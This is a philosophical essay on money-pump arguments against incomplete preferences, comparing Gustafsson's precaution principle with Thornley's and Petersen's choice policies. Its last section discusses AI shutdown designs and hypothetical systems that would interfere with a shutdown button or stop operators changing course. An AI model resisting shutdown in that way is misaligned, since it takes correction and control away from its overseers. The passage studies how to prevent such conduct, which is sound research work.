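Seidenfeld and Rabinowicz long disputed this question for exactly tied options, in the case of agents who use backward induction but violate Independence. In *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, a paper in Swedish, Rabinowicz (1995) considers someone who prefers a sure $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but prefers a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million.

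Suppose this person is indifferent between the 10/11 chance of $5 million and a sure $650,000. They have an 11 percent chance of being offered a choice between the two, and will otherwise get nothing. If they plan to take the gamble, they have a 10 percent chance of $5 million. They prefer this to the 11 percent chance of $650,000 they would have if they planned to take the sure sum, even though they would be indifferent once they faced the choice.

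Seidenfeld had argued in 1988 that, since either option would be acceptable later, both plans are acceptable at the start. He needed this step to prove that swapping tied options in a plan never makes the plan unacceptable, a principle that people who violate Independence can break. Rabinowicz replies that the step depends on how the person predicts a choice between tied options, and he describes three possibilities:

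- They expect to follow their plan unless they have a reason to depart from it. They can then carry out either plan, and only the plan to take the gamble is acceptable.
- They treat the tied options as equally likely. They then can't count on completing either plan. All they can decide at the start is to go on and take one option or the other.
- They count a plan as available if they might complete it. Starting on either plan then gives them a 5 percent chance of $5 million and a 5.5 percent chance of $650,000, so both plans are acceptable.

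Only the last of these supports Seidenfeld's step, but it undermines another assumption of his proof, that the agent's choices come from a fixed ranking of plans. If the gamble were not available later, starting on the plan to take the sure sum would give an 11 percent chance of $650,000 and nothing else. The value of starting on a plan therefore depends on which other plans are available.

The dispute continued in the journal *Theory and Decision*. Seidenfeld (2000) replied in *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility* that his proof covers only agents with stable preferences. He used tie-breaking rules to argue that if someone violates Independence in this way and uses backward induction, their indifference between the two options can't stay stable at every choice node. Rabinowicz (2000) tried to answer the objection in *Preference stability and substitution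 of indifferents* by clarifying what stability means. Seidenfeld (2000) replied again in *The Independence Postulate, Hypothetical and Called-off Acts*, where he constructed two options that are both acceptable in the same series of choices, although the agent strictly prefers one to the other.

Kay's options aren't tied and her preferences satisfy Independence, so none of this settles what she should expect. But she can make the same three kinds of prediction. If she expects to follow her plan unless she prefers to depart from it, she can plan to refuse every offer and expect to keep the holiday, so she pays nothing in either the three-offer tree or the Precaution Money Pump. If she treats the options as equally likely, she pays in the three-offer tree. If she knows only that she might choose either, she has only a set of possible outcomes and still needs a rule, such as precaution, for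 comparing sets.

### Certainty about a tie-breaking rule

Kay may know exactly what she does whenever she has no preference. The table shows three such habits applied to the original Precaution Money Pump.

| What she does when she has no preference | Node 4 | Node 3 | Node 2 | Node 1 | She ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the holiday | keeps A | refuses | refuses | refuses | A |
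| Takes the course | takes B⁻ | takes B | refuses | refuses | B |
| Accepts the offer | takes B⁻ | takes B | pays $2 | pays $1 | A⁻ |

If she habitually favours the holiday, or habitually favours the course, she chooses as if she had a complete ranking and avoids the pump. If she habitually accepts offers, she takes B⁻ over A and A⁻⁻ over B. Since she also prefers A to A⁻⁻ and B to B⁻, her choices form a cycle, and the travel agent can exploit her as he could exploit the coffee drinker, without relying on precaution.

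Minimal Unidimensional Precaution forbids Kay to accept the first trade in the travel agent's first scheme, even if she is certain that she always takes the course. Precaution seems pointless in that case, because she knows that accepting will leave her with the course, and she doesn't prefer the holiday to the course.

Gustafsson considers this objection, citing the exchange between Seidenfeld and Rabinowicz. He replies that his derivation makes no assumptions about the agent's credences, so its premises should be just as plausible when she is certain what she would do. He suspects that the case seems puzzling because of a related objection, that if Kay is certain she would follow a tie-breaking rule, it would be irrational for her not to. This claim would make paying the dollar irrational and so block the derivation, but it contradicts Decision-Tree Separability.

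He is right about the derivation, since none of its steps depends on what Kay expects to do. He is also right to distinguish predicting a choice from being required to make it. A passenger may be certain that she will pick the aisle seat even though it would not be irrational for her to pick the window. A tie-breaking rule binds Kay only if something other than her confidence makes it binding, such as a plan she has adopted or an offer she has refused.

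### The premises an objector can reject

But the objector doesn't have to claim that the rule is binding. The Irrationality of Single Sourings requires the agent to know the decision tree, but puts no condition on what she expects to do in it. One could restrict it to agents who, given their expectations, prefer X to the prospect of moving on. In the travel agent's first scheme, if Kay accepts the trade and has a chance s of swapping back, her expected scores are 2 + 7s and 10 − 9s. She prefers her holiday to this only if s is at least 8/9. The derivation would then require her to refuse the trade only when she is at least that likely to pay the dollar.

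The objector would also have to restrict the Principle of Unexploitability, since it rules out Kay's paying the dollar regardless of what she expected when she gave up the holiday. The objector could limit the principle to agents who follow a plan that leads to a soured outcome while expecting that outcome. This would leave the main argument against cyclic preferences intact, because the coffee drinker in the Upfront Money Pump knows that the first choice will leave them with A⁻. The restricted principle would also still rule out the payment in the three-offer tree, where Kay also knows what she is buying.

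One could also accept that the sequence is irrational and reject Rational Decomposition. Rabinowicz's repaired counterexample already has this form, because its agent is highly confident of keeping B but turns out to be wrong.

Suppose Kay leaves the second choice to a friend who picks the course 99 times out of 100. Accepting the first trade then has expected scores of (2.07, 9.91). Kay has a gap between this and the holiday, so accepting doesn't seem irrational. If the friend pays to swap back, Kay has had bad luck. But if Kay makes the second choice herself and is just as reliable, Gustafsson's derivation implies that she must not accept, so she has to be more careful about herself than about her friend. Gustafsson could answer that when Kay pays the dollar herself, the loss is her own doing and not bad luck. That is true, but it suggests that her mistake was paying the dollar, and Decision-Tree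 Separability implies that paying it was not a mistake.

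## Policies that follow plans or remember refused offers

Kay's preferences between her two remaining options gave her no reason not to pay the dollar. If paying was a mistake, the reason must come from earlier in the series, from a plan she had made or an offer she had refused. A policy that uses such reasons might let her keep both her preferential gaps and her money. But most of these policies conflict with Decision-Tree Separability, because they make the verdict on a choice depend on options she can no longer reach.

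### Keeping what one has

The simplest policy, which economists call status quo maintenance, is to accept a trade only if one strictly prefers what is on offer to what one has. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, uses a model of incomplete preferences to explain why people tend to stick with what they have and why they put off choosing. This explanation does not show that sticking with what one has is rational.

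The policy protects Kay's money. She has booked the holiday and doesn't prefer the course to it, so she refuses the travel agent's first trade and never hears the offer that would cost her a dollar. In the Precaution Money Pump, she refuses all four offers because she prefers none of them to the holiday. As long as her preferences are transitive, any series of trades she accepts leaves her with something she prefers to what she started with.

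The trouble is that she misses free improvements. Suppose she can exchange the holiday for the course, and then the course for the same holiday with a dollar refunded (A⁺). She doesn't prefer the course to the holiday, so she refuses the first trade and ends up with A. Two trades would have given her A⁺, and neither would have gone against her preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes this point in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which he posted under the name EJT. His target is John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who had suggested the policy in a post called *Why Subagents?*

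Missing the refund isn't exploitation, so by Gustafsson's standard it is less serious than paying a dollar for nothing. But Kay can foresee the refund as easily as a loss, and ignoring it seems foolish. The policy also gives a lot of weight to what she happens to have booked, since someone with the same preferences who had booked the course would hold on to it just as firmly. It gives no guidance to someone who is choosing between two coats and owns neither.

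### Remembering refused offers

Thornley instead proposes a policy of never choosing an option that one likes less than an option one has already turned down. Under this policy Kay may accept the travel agent's first trade. In doing so she turns down the original holiday, so she may not then pay a dollar to get it back. She ends up with either the holiday or the course and pays nothing.

Thornley argues that the policy never makes agents act against a strict preference, provided their strict preferences are transitive, they know the offers in advance, and they use backward induction. Suppose Kay has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. If she prefers X to Y, the policy forbids Y and leaves her with Z. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, she would prefer X to both Y and Z, and backward induction would have led her to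 take X.

The assumption about transitivity matters. Suppose a coffee drinker prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. They can keep A or move on to a choice between B and C. Without the policy, they would take B at the second node, so they would keep A at the first, because they prefer it to B. With the policy, they may not take B after giving up A, so moving on would leave them with C, although they prefer B. They might well move on anyway, because they don't prefer A to C. Kay's preferences are transitive, so this can't happen to her.

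Thornley argues that the policy also defeats the Precaution Money Pump. He rejects one of the pump's premises and doesn't go through the four offers. For Kay, the offers work out as follows.

| Node | Offer | Already turned down | What the policy allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B⁻ | A⁻, A⁻⁻, B | only refusing, since B⁻ is worse than B |
| 3 | B | A⁻, A⁻⁻ | accepting or refusing |
| 2 | A⁻⁻ | A⁻ | only refusing, since A⁻⁻ is worse than A⁻ |
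| 1 | A⁻ | nothing | accepting or refusing |

If Kay refuses to pay at node 1, she will therefore end up with A or B. The policy doesn't forbid her to pay there, because she has not turned anything down yet. Precaution forced her to pay when she ignored her past refusals, but now it forbids her to pay, because A⁻ is worse than A and she doesn't prefer it to B.

She does need precaution for this last step. Under the dominance or preventative rule, she could remember every refusal and still pay at node 1, because she can't rank A⁻ against the course. So Thornley's policy protects her from later mistakes but, contrary to his claim, does not by itself make her immune to every pump against incomplete preferences.

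Whether the policy protects an agent also depends on what counts as turning something down. Suppose that in the Dual-Souring Money Pump Kay goes to the counter that offers A⁻ or B. She could have had A at the other counter, but she never refused an offer of A itself. If only direct refusals count, she may take A⁻, and the policy hasn't protected her. If choosing this counter counts as turning down everything available at the other, she must take B, which avoids the loss. Thornley's proof refers to options that were available earlier, which fits this wider reading.

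The policy can also leave Kay with nothing she may choose. Suppose she turns down A, then turns down B, and then has to choose between A⁻ and B⁻. Each is worse than something she refused. Thornley relies on backward induction to keep agents out of such positions, but Kay's strict preferences don't rule out refusing B, since that might get her A⁻, and she doesn't prefer B to A⁻. Precaution would rule it out, because refusing B might also lead to B⁻, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything she prefers to B.

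### Petersen's rule

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, that covers both the first choice and the later ones. It builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). An agent following Strong Maximality first excludes every option to which they strictly prefer another, and then excludes any remaining option that is tied with an excluded one. Kay needs only the first step.

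The dynamic version has two conditions. At each node, the agent considers the plans still available and keeps those that pass Strong Maximality. From these, the agent picks any plan that was not worse than another plan they could have followed earlier. The second condition serves the same purpose as Thornley's policy. Since it applies only to plans that have passed the first, it never makes the agent act against a preference.

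Petersen proves that agents who use this rule in a known tree without chance events can reach every outcome that passes Strong Maximality at the start, and no other outcome. They therefore never end up with one outcome when they could have had another they prefer. This is more than Gustafsson demands, because it rules out missed gains as well as losses. The proof requires only what Bradley calls Suzumura consistency, not transitivity. Suzumura consistency rules out any cycle of preferences and ties that contains at least one strict preference.

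Someone like Kay, whose preferences are transitive, always has at least one plan she may follow. The tree has finitely many outcomes and her preferences contain no cycles, so there is at least one outcome to which she prefers no other. A plan to get that outcome meets both conditions, because she has fewer options at later nodes and still prefers none of them to it. She may change plans on the way, but only to another plan that was not worse than anything she could have had at the start, so she never ends up with something worse than an option she passed up.

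In the Precaution Money Pump, Kay prefers A to A⁻ and A⁻⁻, and B to B⁻, so only A and B pass at node 1. She refuses the first two demands for money. At node 3 she may take the course, and if she doesn't, she keeps the holiday at node 4. The table compares this policy with the two others, assuming that Kay follows each one without a further rule such as precaution.

| Tree | Trades only for something better | Remembers refused offers | Petersen's rule |
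|---|---|---|---|
| The travel agent's first scheme | A | A or B | A or B |
| A for B, then B for A⁺ | A | A, A⁺ or B | A⁺ or B |
| Precaution Money Pump | A | A⁻, A or B | A or B |

The coffee drinker who had to act against a preference under Thornley's policy also does better under this one. B is worse than A and C is worse than B, so only A passes at the start, and the drinker keeps it.

Petersen extends the result to trees with chance events. In the simplest case, the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. For example, the chance of rain is the same whatever Kay plans to do if it rains. In this case, she can pick an acceptable plan at each node without asking whether she will stick to it.

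This method can fail if the probability depends on her plan, for instance because someone predicts her later choice and acts on the prediction. It can also fail for people with complete preferences. Petersen then turns to backward induction and a procedure by Rabinowicz. When a later choice could go more than one way, the agent solves the tree once for each possibility and picks the solution they like best. Ordinary Strong Maximality is not enough here, because an option can pass at a later node even if it is worse than something the agent gave up, as A⁻ is when Kay compares it only with B. The result holds again with Dynamic Strong Maximality. Petersen assumes that agents have exact probabilities, so the theorems do not cover people like Sally, who has a range of probabilities for rain.

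### Gustafsson's case against sticking to plans

Someone with preferential gaps can avoid every loss by following a policy like Petersen's, but that doesn't show that doing so would be rational. Gustafsson examines six accounts of how adopting a plan might keep people to it and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments.

| Approach | What happens when someone adopts a plan | Gustafsson's main objection |
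|---|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | They follow it even if they prefer not to | It is irrational to choose against one's overall preference |
| Revision | They come to prefer following it | If they need new preferences to escape, the old ones still seem irrational |
| Constraint | They lose the ability to depart from it | People can still depart from plans they have made |
| Second-Order | They keep their preferences but gain a higher-order preference for being steadfast | Their overall preferences should already include this |
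| Fine-Grained | They care whether they reached an outcome by sticking to it | Having once made a plan is no reason to care about it |
| Conservative | They follow it unless they prefer not to | The reason for the plan may have disappeared |

The Revision and Constraint approaches also change the decision problem. If Kay can rewrite her preferences or bind herself at node 1, the tree should include that as an extra option. The travel agent could then attach a high enough cost to that option to make it unattractive, and Kay would again be choosing among his original offers.

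The Fine-Grained approach is harder to dismiss. Gustafsson discusses an example by Mark Machina in which a mother has a treat that she can't divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat. It seems reasonable for her to care that Benjamin could have won, even though that possibility is already gone.

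Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that a treat Abigail gets fairly is a different outcome from one she gets unfairly. He sees no such difference in a money pump. Kay could say that she minds having a soured holiday after giving up the original one, but he thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, since the original holiday is a sunk cost by the time she faces the choice.

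The Conservative Approach suits Kay best. Unlike the coffee drinker in the Upfront Money Pump, she can stick to a plan to refuse every offer without acting against a preference. Gustafsson accepts that his objection to the Counter-Preferential Approach does not apply here. He also accepts that if rationality required people to follow the Conservative Approach, both his derivation of Minimal Unidimensional Precaution and his money pump for Completeness would fail.

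So Gustafsson has to show that departing from such a plan is not irrational. Suppose Kay planned to keep the holiday and has reached node 4, where she can get B⁻, which is the course minus an extra dollar. When she made her plan, she did not prefer it to a plan that ends with B⁻. Presumably she didn't plan to get B⁻ only because she could have had the course without paying the dollar. She no longer has that option, so the reason no longer applies. Gustafsson concludes that it doesn't seem irrational to depart from the plan and take B⁻. Taking B⁻ would make her refusal at node 3 look irrational, but he doesn't think this affects what she should do now.

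The Conservative Approach goes back to a 1995 paper by Rabinowicz. Gustafsson finds it unclear whether Rabinowicz thought it irrational to depart from such a plan. Rabinowicz instead stressed that people can reasonably expect themselves to follow it.

### What memory can add at the last node

Kay can answer that she relies on having passed up B, not on a plan. Under Thornley's policy she doesn't need to have made a plan, and under Petersen's she may change it. Taking B⁻ would complete a series of choices in which she turns down the course and then pays a dollar more for it.

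Gustafsson's premise about single sourings already implies that such a series is irrational. At node 4 Kay can still avoid completing the series, and it seems natural to say that she is rationally required to do so at that point. This suggestion is compatible with Rational Decomposition but conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability.

The appeal to sunk costs is less convincing here than usual. People who sit through a bad film because they have paid for the ticket make the mistake of letting a past loss outweigh their present preference for spending the evening another way. Kay has no present preference for B⁻ over A that her memory could outweigh, so remembering does not make her worse off by her own standards.

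Putting the mistake at the last node also gives better verdicts in some of the earlier cases. Kay may buy the green coat and keep it, even though the shop would charge a dollar to exchange it for the blue one, because only the exchange is irrational. She also doesn't have to be more careful about her own later choice than about an equally reliable friend's.

A drawback of this view is that it can treat people differently even when they have the same preferences and face the same choice. Suppose two such customers are each choosing between the holiday and the course for a dollar extra. One has already turned down the course without the extra charge, and the other was never offered it. The first is not permitted to take the course now, but the second is. Elga made much the same objection to treating Sally's two bets as a sequence. Someone who defends memory has to accept the difference, and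 can only add that neither customer has to give up anything they prefer.

Decision-Tree Separability may seem obvious because we mostly test it on people for whom memory makes no difference. If someone has complete, transitive preferences and uses backward induction, they never end up choosing something worse than an option they turned down, so remembering refused offers would not change what they do. It would change what people with cyclic preferences do, but this policy would sometimes require them to act against a preference, which is a good reason to reject it. If someone's preferences have gaps but are transitive, and they have enough foresight, memory can prevent a loss without overriding any preference. Intuitions from the other cases may not carry over to this one.

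As precaution stands, however, remembering refused offers blocks Gustafsson's argument only if rationality requires Kay to act on that memory. If taking B⁻ at node 4 would be unwise but not irrational, then B⁻ is still a rationally allowed outcome of refusing at node 3, even if Kay would never take it. Precaution then makes her take B at node 3 and pay at node 1. Her defenders must either say that taking B⁻ is irrational or restate precaution in terms of what she expects to do.

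Thornley needs only the weaker claim that agents reliably remember what they refused, because his main question is about behaviour. He is replying to an argument in AI safety that sufficiently advanced systems will act as if they maximised expected utility, since otherwise they would sometimes choose a strategy when a better one was available. Even if the rational status of a choice is independent of the past, this argument also requires the systems to be disposed to choose without regard to options they can no longer reach. Thornley thinks this is easy to doubt, because remembering what it refused prevents losses for an agent and, given his assumptions, never goes against its preferences.

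### Does memory complete the agent's preferences?

Suppose Kay turns down the course and from then on always chooses the holiday over the course at a dollar extra. This is hard to distinguish from preferring the holiday. If there is no difference, she has filled in part of her ranking and escapes the pump only by giving up some of the preferences that made her vulnerable, so Gustafsson's objection to the Revision Approach applies to her.

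The answer depends partly on what preferences are. If they are just patterns of choice, the charge is correct for that pair of options. If they are dispositions to rank options when comparing them, as Gustafsson thinks, Kay can still rank neither option above the other. She declines B⁻ because of what she has already turned down.

Her behaviour can also show that her preferences still have gaps. Suppose Kay doesn't know what offers are coming. She chooses the holiday over the course, later swaps it for the course, and then refuses to swap back for the holiday with a dollar refunded. Thornley's policy allows all of this, since the course is not worse than anything she has turned down. But no complete and transitive ranking fits the three choices. Given her first choice, such a ranking can't place the course above the holiday, so it must place the holiday with the refund above the course, which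 conflicts with her refusal to swap back.

But once Kay has turned down something better than one of the two options in every pair with a preferential gap, her policy will never leave her free to choose either. How soon this happens depends on how long she must remember her refusals. If she once turned down a holiday with $100 off, a lifelong policy would forbid her ever to book the same holiday at full price, even if her only alternative was to stay at home. That would go against her preferences. So the policy is reasonable only within a series of offers she knows in advance, which is also the condition under which Thornley's proof applies.

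Petersen reports a further argument for completion, which doesn't involve memory. Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that incomplete preferences lead agents to choose strategies that are worse than others available to them. Treating Kay as two people, a parent and a painter who can each veto a trade, shows how this might push her towards a complete ranking. In the tree with A⁺, the parent vetoes exchanging the holiday for the course, and the painter would veto exchanging the course for the holiday with the refund. Both would gain by agreeing to allow the two trades, since each scores A⁺ higher than A. But Kay would then choose as if she preferred A⁺ to B and B to A.

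This works against Kay if she trades only for something better. But if she follows Petersen's rule, she already avoids ending up with A in this tree, so the parent and the painter have nothing to gain from an agreement. It also doesn't matter much if she is unsure which offers will come. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the travel agent will offer A⁺ after she accepts the course. If she accepts the course and plans to take A⁺ if it is offered, her expected scores are (6.5, 6.5). If she keeps the holiday, they are (10, 2). Neither plan is better, so she may choose either.

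Petersen calls the worry that an agent's choices will gradually come to look like those of someone with complete preferences the "Trammelling Concern". The reply is to distinguish the options an agent may choose from those they must choose and the one they do choose. Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it preferred the hay or had to choose it. Similarly, an agent in a known decision tree may begin with several acceptable plans, and following one doesn't show that the others were unacceptable.

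### Options that nobody foresaw

The reply works less well when the agent doesn't know that some options exist. Suppose Kay thinks she is making a final choice between the holiday with a dollar refunded and the course, and takes the course. To her surprise, the travel agent then lets her swap it for the holiday without the refund. She can't rank the course against this holiday, so if this were a fresh choice she could take either. But the holiday without the refund is worse than the one she passed up. Petersen extends Dynamic Strong Maximality to such cases by forbidding agents to choose anything worse than an option they knew they could have had. Kay therefore has to keep the course, so her past choice rules out a swap that her preferences alone would allow.

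Petersen shows that this narrowing has limits, at least in trees without chance events. It never happens if the new choices contain only outcomes that the agent already knew were available. If new outcomes appear and preferences are transitive, the agent can still choose freely among options they can't rank, as long as they don't strictly prefer any other outcome to any of those options. Kay could therefore still choose freely between the best holiday and the best course she had come across.

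A more general bound applies when outcomes fall into classes such that the agent can rank any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes. However many choices the agent makes, at least one outcome from each class stays open. But this assumes that comparability is transitive, and for Kay it is not. She can compare the holiday with one that costs eight dollars more, and she prefers the course to the more expensive holiday, but she can't compare the original holiday with the course. The bound covers only agents whose gaps no sum of money can close, and most people's gaps are probably more like Kay's.

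### Gaps in proposals for AI shutdown

These details matter to Thornley and Petersen partly because some designs for AI systems that do not resist shutdown rely on preferential gaps. A system that preferred to run for longer would have a reason to stop people from pressing its shutdown button, and one that preferred to stop sooner would have a reason to get someone to press it. Thornley proposes building systems with preferential gaps between courses of events that differ in when shutdown happens. In a comment on his own post, Petersen argues that complete preferences might not work, because a system that has them, along with certain other properties it needs to be useful, won't reliably allow shutdown.

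A rule that removed the gaps would therefore defeat the purpose. In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that Petersen's rule completes the system's preferences at the start. The system picks one acceptable plan, perhaps one in which nobody presses the button, and then acts as if it preferred that plan. It might even prevent its operators from changing course. He argues that safety depends on how the system behaves after it has chosen, so it helps little that another plan was acceptable at the outset.

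Petersen answers that the set of acceptable plans matters because it shows where the system lacks a preference. If plans with different shutdown times are all acceptable, the system prefers none of them to another, so it has no reason to make one more likely by interfering with the button. This doesn't settle what the system will do when it has no reason either way. Petersen agrees that Dynamic Strong Maximality is not enough to make a system safe to shut down, and that Thornley's proposal needs its further requirements on how the system chooses between plans.
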